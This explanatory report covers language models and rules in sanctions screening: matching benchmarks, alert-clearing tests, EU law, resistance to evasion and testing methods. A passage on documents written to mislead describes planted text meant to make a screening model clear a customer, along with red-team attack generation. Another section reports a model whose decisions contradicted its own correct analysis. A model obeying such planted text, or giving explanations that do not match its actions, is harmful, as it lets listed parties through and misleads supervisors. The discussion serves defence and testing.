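Newer models did not reliably do better on this task. GPT-4o, released in 2024, beat both GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. Opus had the best precision in the table and the worst recall, so it seems to have required more evidence to match two records. Much stronger models have appeared since, but a bank shouldn't assume that they will avoid missing matches. It can check by running a few hundred known matches through any new version before switching.

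*When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026) compared a language model with a set of rules on 2,194 pairs of product records from two online shops. Adding examples and guidance on product codes to the prompt lowered the model's recall from 90.2% to 84.6%.

More encouragingly, the rules and the model in that study often failed on different pairs. Only the rules were right on 67 pairs, only the model was right on 64, and both were wrong on 41. A person who correctly settled just the 131 disagreements, 6% of all pairs, would cut the errors from more than 100 to 41. These were shop products, whose sellers had no reason to disguise them, but OpenSanctions' sanctions data shows the same pattern.

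### Judging an alert under a written policy

A reviewer who clears alerts must decide whether there is clear evidence, under the bank's policy, that the customer is *not* the listed party, which is a narrower question than whether two records match. Huyut (2026), who works at a Turkish bank, tested models on this question in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* Huyut generated 12,200 fictional customers from 7,103 entries for people on the public UK and EU lists.

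Of these, 1,200 were listed people. Some appeared under their exact listed name or an alias, and others under a name with a Turkish spelling, a changed word order or typing errors. Half had a birth date that matched the list, and half had a date with a small mistake. The 11,000 innocent customers included namesakes with clearly different birth dates, people with a listed person's birth date but a different, similar-looking family name, and a general population.

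Ordinary fuzzy matching (token set, with a threshold of 85) generated the alerts. It found every listed person whose name appeared exactly, as an alias or with the words in a different order, and 99% of those whose names had typing errors. It found only 69% of the people whose Arabic names had Turkish spellings, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. Adding text embeddings increased this to 74%, and increased recall for Turkish spellings of Cyrillic names from 90.5% to 96%.

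The 291-word policy let a reviewer close an alert only if the birth date conflicted with every listed date or the name was different, not just a spelling variant. A swapped day and month, a year off by one, or one wrong digit in the day didn't count as a conflict. Huyut gave each fuzzy-matching alert to three open-weight models. A bank can run these on its own machines, which matters in Turkey because banks there must keep their information systems in the country. For comparison, a simple rule applied only the date part of the policy.

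| Who clears the alerts | Innocent customers sent to investigators, per 1,000 screened | Listed people wrongly cleared | The same, without 21 faulty records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (every alert goes on) | 135.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Date rule | 24.4 | 1.8% | 0% |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 16.9 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| qwen3.8-flash-next | 7.0 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| gemma-4-31b | 0.6 | 1.5% | 1.6% |

The best model for workload, gemma-4-31b, sent 7 innocent customers to investigators where the rule sent 298.

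Those 298 customers are unusual, though, because Huyut gave each of them a listed person's exact birth date and a similar name, so the date rule could not clear them. A real bank would have few such customers, because unrelated people rarely share a full birth date. Where a bank holds reliable dates, the rule might clear nearly every false alarm and leave a model little to do. A model should help more when the date is missing, when the list gives only a year, or when the alert concerns a payment. Huyut used only list entries with a recorded date, so the test doesn't measure the model's value in those cases.

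Fuzzy matching caused more misses than the models did. It raised no alert for 83 of the 1,200 listed people, and the models wrongly cleared another 17 to 25. Because of the low recall on Turkish spellings, Huyut concludes that for a bank with Turkish customers, the matching step before level-1 review is a larger problem than the review itself.

### The error that reversed the safety result

Huyut had registered the hypotheses and tests in advance. A model passed the safety test if its miss rate was at most two percentage points higher than the date rule's, allowing for chance. All three models passed.

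The date rule should have missed nobody, because no listed customer was supposed to have a conflicting date. Huyut traced its misses to one fault in the program that generated the customers. To create a small discrepancy, the program changed one digit of the day of birth. If the result was impossible or above 28, it set the day to 18. Under the policy, that change is a real conflict for someone born on the 30th, so the rule correctly closed the alert. The fault affected 21 customers.

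The models looked as safe as the rule only because they kept alerts open that the policy required them to close. Without those alerts, the rule misses no listed person who has an alert, while the models miss 1.6% to 2.2%. The upper ends of the confidence intervals are 2.5 to 3.2 percentage points, above the two-point margin, so no model passes.

Huyut published both results, and others can check them using the published code and customer records. The pilot run already contained two of the faulty customers, which gave the rule a 1.8% miss rate that nobody investigated. Anyone who builds a similar test can include a rule that cannot fail on correct data and treat every miss as a fault in the test.

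The models failed for different reasons. For 18 of the 21 listed people it cleared, deepseek-v4.1-flash called the date a conflict, although the policy says small date errors don't count. In 11 of its 17 misses, gemma-4-31b called the name a different one, usually because of word order or a typing error. In 17 of its 24 misses, qwen3.8-flash-next described the name as a variant and the date as compatible, then closed the alert anyway. A supervisor who read only the explanation in those cases would have found a correct analysis.

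Huyut's customers are synthetic, but *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 11,846 real alerts from TikTok Pay, a payment service. Of these, 156 were true matches. GPT-4o with no special preparation found 110 of them and cleared 65% of the false alerts. The researchers then let the system send questions to compliance staff when it was unsure and store the answers as dated rules. With 1,000 questions, it found 139 true matches. With 3,121, about one for every four alerts, it found 147 and cleared 88% of the false alerts.

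Nine missed matches out of 156 is 6%, well above the rates in Huyut's test. The comparison is loose because the models and policies differ, but real records are likely to be messier than generated ones. Human reviewers took 12 minutes per alert, compared with 0.41 for the system. The humans have a perfect score in the study, probably because their own decisions served as the right answers, so the results can't show how many matches people miss.

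### Gathering evidence for an investigator

A model that collects material does less harm when it errs, provided the investigator reads the sources. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes a system that searches the web for a person's name, reads the top ten results, scores the risk of doing business with that person from 0 to 1, and writes a justification. People on OFAC's sanctions list averaged 0.73 to 0.86, depending on which of three models the system used. Prolific computer scientists, chosen as people unlikely to have a criminal record, averaged 0.03 or less.

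The test compares sanctioned people with much-published scientists, and the two groups are usually easy to tell apart. A web search for a sanctioned person often returns reports of the sanctions. The test doesn't include the people in a bank's alert queue, who are innocent but share a listed person's name. The system also prompts the model for its confidence that a document describes "a person named" so-and-so, and a document about either Khalid Mehmood would pass. An investigator needs to know which of them the document is about.

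OpenSanctions has found that longer descriptions help to tell people apart. *How LLMs are changing screening* (OpenSanctions, 2026) describes a setup in which one model proposes whether two records match and another looks for reasons to doubt the proposal. If they disagree, a person reviews the pair. In one case, the records of two Chinese politicians had the same name in Chinese characters, birth month and ethnicity, but one listed the man in the Ningxia delegation to the national legislature and the other in Gansu's. The second model objected, so the pair went to manual review. The models also make strange mistakes. Some have had trouble recognising that a defence minister could later become prime minister.

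OpenSanctions uses its second model to challenge matches because it wants to avoid merging two different people. A bank that copies this arrangement for alert review should instead use the second model to look for reasons to keep an alert open, because closing it is the dangerous decision.

Citations help an investigator check a system's work, but they don't guarantee that its conclusion is right. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that triages money-laundering alerts and must cite its evidence and list any evidence against its recommendation. Its citations were valid 98% of the time, but its F1 for deciding which alerts to escalate was 0.62. A system would get that score if it found 62% of the alerts that need escalation and was right about 62% of those it escalated.

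### Dividing the work between rules, models and people

Together, these tests support using a rule for dates, a model for names, and human reviewers to check the alerts the model closes. Huyut recommends a similar approach but did not test it.

Computing the date status by rule would remove every miss caused by a misread date. A one-line code check that the decision agrees with the model's own assessment would remove the misses where the two conflict. If the models' judgements of names stayed the same, a rough estimate based on the causes of the misses is that, at best, deepseek-v4.1-flash would miss 3 listed people instead of 21, qwen3.8-flash-next 1 instead of 24 and gemma-4-31b 11 instead of 17. Gemma's remaining errors are all names that it wrongly called different, so people should check those closures most closely.

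The date rule gives a wrong result only when a date is wrong. The UK list had the wrong month of birth for Dmitriy Shevchenko for three days, so software should reopen closed alerts whenever a list entry changes.

The model may contribute less than the headline figures suggest. Suppose, with invented figures, that the bank with 50,000 false alarms has usable dates for 90% of them and that the rule closes all of these. People could review the remaining 5,000 in about 830 hours, compared with 8,300 for all 50,000. If a model then closes 4,000 of the 5,000 because the names differ, and people re-check 800 of those closures, the total falls to 300 hours. The rule has saved about 7,500 hours and the model another 530.

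That last saving creates most of the new risk, and random checks control it poorly. If the model has wrongly closed one listed person's alert among the 4,000, a sample of 800 has only a 20% chance of including it. Sampling is better at finding repeated errors, such as treating a mistyped name as a different name, which a bank can then fix for every alert. When there are few enough closures, it makes more sense for people to review them all, in an order based on the model's assessment. A bank that screens payments, or has many customers with no recorded birth date, has far more than 5,000 undecided alerts and a better case for letting the model close some.

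### The EU rule on automated decisions

The European Union's new anti-money-laundering law, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), will give banks in the EU a legal reason to keep people involved when it begins to apply on 10 July 2027. Article 76(5) allows firms to make decisions through automated processes or AI systems if they meet three conditions.

- The system may use only data that the firm obtained under the regulation's chapter on customer due diligence.
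- A decision to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, or to raise or lower the level of checks needs "meaningful human intervention" to ensure that it is accurate and appropriate.
- The customer can get an explanation and challenge the decision, except where it concerns a report of suspicious activity.

The article doesn't mention sanctions alerts. Refusing a customer because of a match clearly falls under it. Closing an alert is less clear, because it is only one step towards accepting the customer. But if a model closes the alert and the account then opens automatically, no person has taken part in the decision to accept the customer, and it is hard to see how that meets the condition. Huyut notes that the more alerts a model closes, the fewer decisions people take part in, and that listed people get through among the closed alerts. A human reviewer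 who sees only the escalated alerts would miss them. Regulators will have to settle whether checking a sample of closures counts as "meaningful".

The condition on data could limit evidence gathering, because a firm would need to show that web searches and old internal notes count as due diligence data before a model could use them. OpenSanctions also has doubts about using internal notes. The private bank Coutts's file on the British politician Nigel Farage, which leaked in 2023, contained insults alongside financial facts, and a model might treat both as evidence.

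To satisfy the right to an explanation, a bank needs a record it can defend. A model's written justification is a weak record, as the contradictory closures in Huyut's test show. A better record contains the two dates and the rule's result, the two names and the model's assessment of them, the model and policy versions, and the name of the person who approved the decision.

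## Hardening screening against people who adapt to it

The matching tests described so far used records that nobody had altered to evade the software. Huyut used a program to generate misspelled customer records, and Smith and colleagues did not test resistance to deliberate evasion in their benchmark. But listed parties can adapt to a check, so a rule that worked well on last year's records may fail once those parties know what it looks for.

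### When faking a record pays

Researchers call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule, and a Contestant, who can change his details before the Jury applies it. In the paper's example, a school notices that pupils from homes with many books do well, and uses the number of books to decide whom to admit. Parents can then buy books that nobody reads, and the number no longer predicts how well a pupil will do.

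Let x be a person's true record and x′ the same record after a change. The rule gives f(x′) = 1 if the record passes and 0 if it raises an alert. Let G be the value of passing and c(x, x′) the cost of the change. The person chooses the x′ that makes this as large as possible:

G × f(x′) − c(x, x′)

*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) models this choice with an explicit gain, G, from passing. If leaving the record alone costs nothing, a person alters it only when the rule would stop the true record and some passing record costs less than G to reach. A rule that looks strict on true records may therefore let through everyone who can make such a change for less than G.

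Suppose a listed party can take 15 points off its name score with almost no effort. A bank that wants to catch people whose true score is 95 must then flag every score of 80 or above. In the opening example, lowering the threshold to 80 increased false alarms from 2,000 to 50,000. It is usually cheaper to add evidence that is harder to alter.

Researchers usually measure the cost of changing a record by the statistical distance between the original and the altered version, according to *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026). This measure works poorly for company names, because registering a company costs the same whether or not its name resembles a listed one.

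*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) points out that adaptation reduces accuracy only when the right answer was a refusal. An innocent customer who adds his middle name so that the bank stops confusing him with a listed namesake is also adapting to the rule, but the bank gets the right result.

### What each kind of evidence costs to fake

Suppose a buyer earns $20,000 on every AI server it diverts. The seller could rely on any of four kinds of evidence, with these invented costs.

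| Evidence the seller relies on | Cost of faking it | Smallest order for which faking pays |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer's name doesn't resemble a listed one | $100 for another spelling | 1 server |
| The buyer is a registered company | $5,000 for a new company | 1 server |
| The buyer has two years of payments to and from other firms | $300,000 | 16 servers |
| The buyer has a working data hall that an inspector can test | $4 million | 201 servers |

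On an order of 10 servers, the buyer gains $200,000, which is enough to cover getting past the name check and the company registration but not faking a payment history. On 100 servers, only the data hall is too expensive to fake. On 750, the size of the first Thai order, the buyer gains $15 million, and even faking the data hall would be profitable. So a seller should ask for evidence that is more expensive to fake as the order grows. It can also reduce the buyer's gain by capping a new customer's first orders, provided it counts all the orders that the same evidence will allow.

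Evidence that is expensive to fake can still fail to establish what a screener needs to know. Cadence's finance team trusted Central South CAD Center's payment history, which showed only that somebody paid. Site visits have a different weakness, because a buyer may be able to stage one without building a real site. Prosecutors allege that the Supermicro defendants did this with replica servers, which must cost far less than real ones.

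Screening also burdens honest buyers. Hardt and colleagues concentrate on cases where each state has its own price, so a household that already owns the books pays nothing to show them. Similarly, a genuine cloud company already has its data hall and needs only a site visit to prove it. But a genuine new company has no payment history and can't get one quickly, so a small first order is fairer to it than a refusal.

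Names, new registrations and signed certificates are easy to fake, so passing a check on any of them should count for little. The best evidence is a working site that someone has tested, and facts confirmed by parties with nothing to gain from the deal, such as an electricity company.

Hardt and colleagues found some support for planning this way in data on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Some features of spam are hard to change because changing them defeats the purpose of the message, as when a spammer removes a link to malware. A classifier that accounted for this difficulty beat a standard one even when spammers adapted only slightly and the estimates of difficulty were rough.

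### How matching models cope with altered records

Training a model on altered records can help. Chourasia, Kapoor and Patil (2026), in *Structure-Guided Entity Resolution*, trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to match names for Dream11, an Indian fantasy sports platform. To 20,000 labelled pairs they added altered copies, in which they swapped the two names, reordered the parts of a name or removed spaces. They tested the model on 50,000 real pairs containing no name from the training set.

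| System | F1 | True matches missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance, threshold 0.8 | 0.726 | 298 |
| GPT-4o with examples in the prompt | 0.911 | 79 |
| Llama trained on the original pairs | 0.946 | 41 |
| Llama trained on original and altered pairs | 0.973 | 30 |
| The same, after first learning to split names into parts | 0.994 | 11 |

The altered copies reduced misses by about a quarter, and teaching the model name structure reduced them much further. But the F1 scores make every system look better than it is. The published accuracy figures imply that about four in five pairs were true matches, so answering "yes" every time would score about 0.89. The model still failed on names with several changes at once, such as a missing space, a reversed order and a scanning error. Most Dream11 users also want their names to match, unlike sanctions evaders.

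Small changes to birth dates affect some screening systems far more than others. Huyut tested a rule that kept an alert open only if the birth dates were identical, and it missed 49% of the listed people because half of them had a slightly altered date. Of the three models, deepseek-v4.1-flash missed 20 of the 559 people with an altered date but only 1 of the 558 with a matching one. The other two showed no clear difference between the groups.

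A bigger model doesn't necessarily handle unfamiliar data better. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scale and Generation*, ran 1,215 training runs on models of up to 8 billion parameters, using nine datasets of products, publications, books and films. Larger models relied more on shortcuts, cues that happen to work in the training data, and could lose precision when the data changed. Models that read both records together transferred to new datasets much better than models that turned each record into a separate embedding. Candidate search often uses separate embeddings because a firm can compute them once and reuse them. It may therefore be the screening stage that handles unfamiliar records worst, and nobody reviews the records it omits.

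Screening payment messages also requires finding names in free text, and a misspelling can cause software to miss a name before any matching begins. *Mind the Gap* (2026) measured how well software detects personal data in misspelled text. A language model had an F1 of 0.869, compared with 0.659 and 0.522 for two older tools.

Earlier studies mostly altered product records. *Deep Entity Matching with Pre-Trained Language Models* (2020), which introduced the matching system Ditto, reported that training on altered records improved Ditto's results by an average of 2.53% on one group of datasets. *Probing the Robustness of Pre-trained Language Models for Entity Matching* (Akbarian Rastaghi, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2022) tested Ditto and an improved version on records with shuffled columns, dropped columns, blanks, irrelevant extra columns or reformatted numbers. F1 fell by an average of 0.4 to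 2.1 points, depending on the system and its training, and by 4.6 points in the worst case. These small drops offer limited reassurance because the test set had only 109 pairs and the alterations changed a record's layout rather than the name itself. Training on altered data helped the improved version in only 3 of 56 tests on datasets it had not trained on.

*Learning from Natural Language Explanations for Generalizable Entity Matching* (2024) ran the opposite test. It edited 300 matching pairs so that they no longer matched, for example by changing a 128-gigabyte memory stick to a 32-gigabyte one. These edits check whether a model relies too heavily on the words that two records share. In screening, a model that did so would raise false alarms by matching records that share words but describe different things.

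The studies suggest that training on altered records protects mainly against the alterations it includes. None tested an opponent who could see the screening result and try again.

### Low scores that nobody reviews

A cascade like Allen and Hatfield's discards pairs with a fuzzy score below 45 before the language model reads them. A listed party therefore has a fixed score to get under, and a true match that scores 44 escapes review just as one that scores 0 does.

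Allen and Hatfield suggest that firms set such bounds from historical data. But those data include only the matches the firm found. If its old software discarded a true match, the records show a correct dismissal, so the data tend to support whatever cut-off the firm was already using.

A firm can get around this by reviewing some of the discards. Consultants call this below-the-line testing, and Projective Group's *The art of tuning sanctions screening* recommends it alongside tests of a stricter threshold. But a purely random sample gives weak assurance. In the earlier example, a cascade discarded about 1.9 million of the two million pairs it received each day. If reviewers check 3,000 random discards and find no match, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 discards is a true match, which still allows for up to about 1,900 missed matches a day.

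Adding birth dates as a second signal makes the sample much more useful. If the pairs are all people and birth dates are evenly spread over sixty years, about 86 of the 1.9 million discards will share an exact birth date by chance. Reviewing them all at ten minutes each takes about 14 hours a day. Accepting the small date errors that Huyut's policy tolerates would allow about 15 possible dates for each person instead of one, raising the number of pairs to around 1,300. A firm could review the exact matches and sample the rest.

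Adding a check improves screening only if a listed party has to defeat it separately from the others. Suppose a name check misses 30% of altered records and a phone check misses 40%. Together they miss 12% if the two are independent. But a new company usually has a new name, address and phone number, so checking all three may work no better than checking one. It is better to combine the name check with a check on something that stays the same, such as the person who signs the contract or the place where the goods end up.

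An evader who can keep trying is more likely to get past any fixed rule. If a system misses five of every 100 variants of a name and an evader picks variants at random, the chance of getting at least one through is 5% with one try, 14% with three and 64% with 20. Limiting applicants to three tries therefore helps a great deal, but only if the firm recognises returning applicants from the contacts and signatories on refused applications.

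### Documents written to mislead

AI has made convincing leases and invoices easier to produce, so paperwork, like names and new companies, is now easy to fake. A model that scores how genuine a document looks is scoring a quality that is now easy to imitate. The defence is to confirm the document with its supposed issuer, using contact details the customer didn't supply. The best evidence for this is the first Thai order, which fell through when the chip maker couldn't verify the customer, despite a signed certificate. One stopped order doesn't show how often the check works, but in this case nobody had to prove that the certificate was false.

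**False registry entries** can do more damage when software combines many records into one company profile. *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* (2026) tested language models that decide whether a new record belongs to an existing profile, and found that false matches rose as profiles grew. Replacing one verified record with a record from a different company, while keeping the profile the same size, also made the model more likely to accept another record from that company. A planted entry could therefore lead the software to merge a shell company's records into an honest firm's profile.

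A nearly empty record can cause the same error by accident, because it contains little that could conflict with other records. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026) gives an example in which a sparse record links a business's Portland and Seattle locations, which should stay separate. It proposes checking each merger before it takes effect and using a threshold that depends on how many fields a record fills in. For screening, it also makes sense to compare a new entry with facts confirmed by an outside source, rather than with the whole accumulated profile, and to store the source and date of every link so that staff can undo it.

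**Text addressed to the model** is a newer problem. A submitted document might contain wording meant to make the model treat the customer as cleared. The general defence is to treat documents as data rather than instructions. One step extracts fixed fields, such as a company number, and ordinary code compares them with independent records. The model that reads the document can add reasons to keep an alert open but is not permitted to close it, so the customer gains little even if the model follows the planted text.

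In Huyut's test, any reply that the software couldn't interpret counted as a decision to escalate, which is a useful safeguard of this kind. Huyut dropped one model after a pilot in which only 59% of its replies were usable. Under that rule, the model's unusable replies would have created extra work instead of clearing listed people.

A firm also has to attack its own system. The security team in *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) expanded 808 starting prompts into about 15,000 attacks, some direct and some hidden in material the model was processing. The most advanced attacks ran for up to 20 turns, with another model choosing the next message each time. The team did this because a fixed benchmark covers only known attacks. A model that resisted 99% of 15,000 attacks would still fail 150 times, so limits on what the model can do matter more than its resistance.

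Human approval is the last safeguard, and the evidence that it works is mixed. It caught the unusual email thread in the Thai order. But analysts at the wholesale bank in the FCA's review cleared true alerts because of pressure to meet targets, and one of Huyut's models often gave a correct analysis but the wrong decision. Approvers need the original document, the independent record, and enough time to compare them.

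### What to keep secret and what to explain

Firms often keep their thresholds confidential so that nobody can aim just below them. Hardt and colleagues warn that "Secrecy is not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. Seven well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to find a threshold on a 100-point scale. Secrecy therefore lasts only if the firm also limits repeated tries and avoids instant, detailed refusals.

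Hiding a rule may even backfire. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) modelled people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. The standard model assumes that people leave their records alone when they can see a rule they can't beat. People who have to guess may alter their records anyway, so the decision-maker learns from distorted data. In the worst case, it makes k times as many mistakes as it would with a visible rule, where k is the largest number of different true records that people can make look identical. Long memories can also multiply the mistakes, by a factor of 10 if each older rule counts 90% as much as the one after it.

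That result applies only partly to screening. Shao and colleagues assume that some rule would classify everyone correctly and that the decision-maker learns the right answer after every case, but a bank seldom learns when it has let a listed party through. The model is a good reason not to rely on secrecy, but it doesn't show that a bank should publish its threshold.

People whom a bank wrongly stops need enough information to clear their names. In the opening example, about one alert in 5,000 was real, so a bank that stopped everyone it flagged and explained nothing would withhold its reasons from about 5,000 innocent customers to keep them from one listed party. The EU's coming right to an explanation of automated decisions also supports giving customers reasons.

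A bank can resolve much of the conflict between explaining a match to a customer and protecting its screening by asking how easily someone could exploit each fact it discloses. Telling a customer that his name resembles a particular list entry reveals little, since the list is public. Asking him for an identity number or a birth record that the bank can verify with the issuer also helps an evader little, because knowing the requirement doesn't make it easy to meet. The exact score, the threshold and the spelling variants the software recognises are more sensitive, and an innocent customer doesn't need them.

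Supervisors need access to firms' screening settings. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, had 45 screening systems tested and found most of them effective overall, but every institution had deficiencies to fix. A firm that hid its settings from outside testers would have left its deficiencies unfixed.

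## Testing a screening system with deliberate evasion

Latvia's central bank could find deficiencies at every institution because its testers knew which names each system should flag. A firm that looks only at its live alerts can't tell which listed parties its software missed, because those parties generate no alerts.

The FCA reports that 70% of the firms that sent it financial-crime returns for 2024–25 used automated screening, and 81% rescreened their customers. Of these, 98% had found no true match among the payments they had screened since 2022. These firms can't tell whether no listed party tried to pay or their software missed every one. To test the software, a firm has to enter disguised versions of listed parties as test customers and count how many the system catches.

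### Running the test, step by step

The tester should take the listed parties from the government's published file, because the copy inside the screening system may be incomplete. According to FinCrime Dynamics' *The sanctions edit*, the British bank Starling learned in January 2023 that its software had compared customers with only a fraction of the sanctions list since 2017. If a system has loaded only 40% of a list, test names from its own copy could all raise alerts, while about 60% of the names from the official file would raise none.

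A random draw would include few unusual entries, so the tester should draw separately from people, companies and ships, from each list, and from names originally written in other alphabets. The test also needs some names that are not on any list, because otherwise a system that flagged every name would get a perfect score. The Jersey Financial Services Commission included a few in its test of 23 firms, described in *Feedback from sanctions thematic questionnaire and screening systems examinations* (2023), and counted how many alerts each name produced.

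Next, the tester alters the records, making one kind of change at a time so that each miss can be traced to a particular change. In its *Thematic review concerning sanctions screening* (2026), Finland's Financial Supervisory Authority (FIN-FSA) removed a letter, replaced a letter or changed the date of birth. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates' *Sanctions Screening Testing Thematic Review* (2021) also recommends testing with typing errors and missing words. A firm can add spellings from official transliteration tables and changes it has seen in its own past cases. A reviewer who compares the altered record with the full list entry should still be able to tell that they describe the same party, because otherwise a system could score well by flagging unrelated parties.

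The tester then screens the altered records with the same software version, threshold and exclusions that the firm uses in live screening. FIN-FSA used the firms' test environments, which had to copy the live ones, and involved no real customers or payments. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA, 2018) requires banks to screen new customers, payments and, whenever a government lists someone new, existing customers, so a test should cover all three routes. It should also enter records where a clerk or a payment message would. At one wholesale bank in the FCA's review, a data feed between two internal systems failed and a set of transactions went unscreened for an extended period. A test that entered records directly into the matching software would have missed this failure.

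The tester traces every miss to the stage that caused it. The examples below come from the FCA, except for Starling's list and Gupta's benchmark of corporate families.

| Stage | What the trace shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| List loading | The system's copy lacks the entry | Starling's partial list |
| Data feed | The customer or payment record never arrived | The wholesale bank's unscreened transactions |
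| Cleaning | The software cut the name short or left a title in it | Long names that exceeded a character limit |
| Exclusions | A setting skipped the name | One-word names and names with digits |
| Candidate search | The right pair has no score | Related companies whose names share no word |
| Scoring | The right pair scored below the threshold | A retail bank with inadequate phonetic and spelling rules |
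| Review | Someone closed the alert | Analysts who skipped escalation to meet targets |
| Freezing | Staff confirmed the match, but money still moved | Staff who didn't know how to restrict an account |

The last two rows mean that a test should continue after the alert appears. Over a quarter of firms told the FCA that they took three to five days on average to close a name alert, and one retail bank released transactions between the alert and the restriction. A tester who plants alerts in the review queue can measure whether staff escalate them and how long the account would have stayed open.

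After each fix, the tester reruns the missed records, because an early failure can hide a later one. For example, if the software cut a name short, the tester can't see how the full name scores until that is fixed. The final retest also needs new names, because a firm can pass a retest on the old ones by adding each missed spelling to its list.

The firm should repeat the test after each change to a list or to the software. In the Jersey test, three of the four firms with adverse findings had been running an outdated version of a screening tool. Seven of the 65 firms that answered the JFSC's earlier questionnaire didn't test changes to their tool before introducing them. A simple routine is to run the same stored records through the tool before and after each change and examine every record whose result differs. In *Regulatory feedback and updates* (2026), the HKMA asks for independent testers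 with relevant expertise, a testing frequency that matches the firm's risk, and prompt repairs.

### What two regulators found

The FCA has assessed the sanctions controls of more than 150 firms since February 2022, partly by testing screening systems. When the test used names exactly as they appear on the UK list, 90% of the alerts raised identified the right party. When it used slightly different forms, such as minor spelling variations, 75% did. Both figures improved over the testing period.

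These figures are the share of alerts that identify the right party, whereas recall is the share of altered names that the system matches to the right party. Suppose a tester enters 1,000 altered names. If the system raises 400 alerts and 300 are correct, the FCA's measure is 75% and recall is 30%. If it raises 1,333 alerts and 1,000 are correct, one for each name, the FCA's measure is still 75% but recall is 100%. The FCA presents the figures as evidence of how well firms detect listed parties, so it may have meant something closer to recall. A firm comparing its own results with these figures should record both measures.

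The causes of the misses are more useful than the percentages. The testers found that titles lowered match scores, long names failed without an alert, and some systems excluded one-word names and names containing digits by default. One wholesale bank's filter recognised ships' names only with a prefix or in a particular format, so it missed the plain name. In several cases only the vendor could explain why a name had raised no alert. A firm that relies on its vendor for this should make access to the vendor's logs and settings a condition of the contract.

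FIN-FSA tested 17 banks and payment companies during 2025. Four did poorly even on exact names. On altered names, only seven achieved good results when screening customers, and five when screening payments. Firms that had outsourced the maintenance of their systems did worse on both exact and altered names. With only 17 firms tested, the cause could be something else the outsourcing firms had in common, such as size, but the result is consistent with the FCA's concern about reliance on vendors.

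In Jersey, 19 of the 23 firms had no adverse findings, which looks much better than the other results. These counts can't be used to rank the countries, though, because each regulator set its own tests and its own standard for a good result.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a system catches every one of n altered records. Its true miss rate p may still be above zero. If p is the chance of missing any one record, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this at 5% gives the highest miss rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

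(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Sixty trials without a miss therefore put the miss rate below about 5%, and 300 put it below about 1%. Drug researchers use the same rule to set an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial has had, and they apply it to subgroups too, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. In screening, the subgroups are the types of alteration, so each type needs its own 300 trials to reach the 1% bound.

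One miss raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two misses raise it to 6.3/n. With one miss in 300 trials, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.6%, and a firm would need about 475 trials with one miss to show that it is below 1%. The tester has to choose the number of trials in advance, because adding trials until the limit falls below the target will pass weak systems too often.

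Requiring 300 trials without a miss also fails many good systems. A system that misses 0.2% of altered records of a given type has only a 55% chance of passing. If the test instead uses 1,000 trials and allows up to four misses, passing still shows a miss rate below 1%, and the same system passes 95% of the time. The longer test is better where altered records are easy to make.

The 300 trials should also use 300 different listed parties. Software with fixed settings gives the same result each time it screens the same record, so repeating a record adds no information, and 300 variants of one name mostly test how well the software detects that name.

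Testing many types also raises the chance that at least one will show no misses by luck. If ten types each have a true miss rate of 1%, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show no misses in 300 trials per type. Running 530 trials per type, or 5,300 in all, brings that chance below 5%.

### The average and the weakest type

A firm that tests enough names can still draw the wrong conclusion if it pools the results. The results below are invented, and every row uses the same 300 listed parties.

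| Change to the record | Misses in 300 | Miss rate | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| One letter replaced | 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| Words reordered | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| Middle name dropped | 6 | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| Different official transliteration | 45 | 15.0% | 19% |
| All together | 54 | 3.6% | |

The system caught 96.4% of the records. But an evader chooses the spelling, and the system misses the other official transliteration for 45 of the 300 parties. When the other rows are included, 45 to 54 parties, or 15 to 18%, have at least one version that the system misses. The firm could raise its overall catch rate to 98.2% by adding another 1,500 exact names to the test, all of which the system catches, without making evasion any harder.

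Real tests show the same pattern. In Huyut's test, overall recall was 93.1%, but recall for the weakest name type was 69%. FIN-FSA found that eight of its 17 firms detected names on Finland's national asset-freezing list poorly or not at all. Its test contained only nine names from that list, so the failures had less effect on the firms' overall results. In a test of 1,000 names, missing all nine would lower the overall result by 0.9 percentage points. A firm should test every entry on a list that short and report the results for each list separately.

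An average detection rate is useful for ordinary errors. If a firm knows how often its clerks drop middle names or mistype letters, it can weight each type of error by its frequency and forecast how many listed parties it would miss by accident. For evasion, it needs to set a minimum detection rate for each type of alteration.

### Checking the test itself

A faulty test generator can make a screening system look better or worse than it is, which can mislead a firm as badly as a fault in the system itself. In Huyut's study, 21 incorrectly generated customers were enough to turn a failed safety test into a pass.

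Suppose the program alters nine of 300 records so much that they no longer describe the listed party. A perfect system would appear to miss 3%, and a firm might lower its threshold to flag those nine, adding false alarms without improving detection. Now suppose 100 of the 300 changes affect only capitals or punctuation. The cleaning step removes these changes, so those records become exact matches and the firm has run only 200 trials of altered spelling. If the system misses none of them, the result shows a miss rate below 1.5% rather than 1%.

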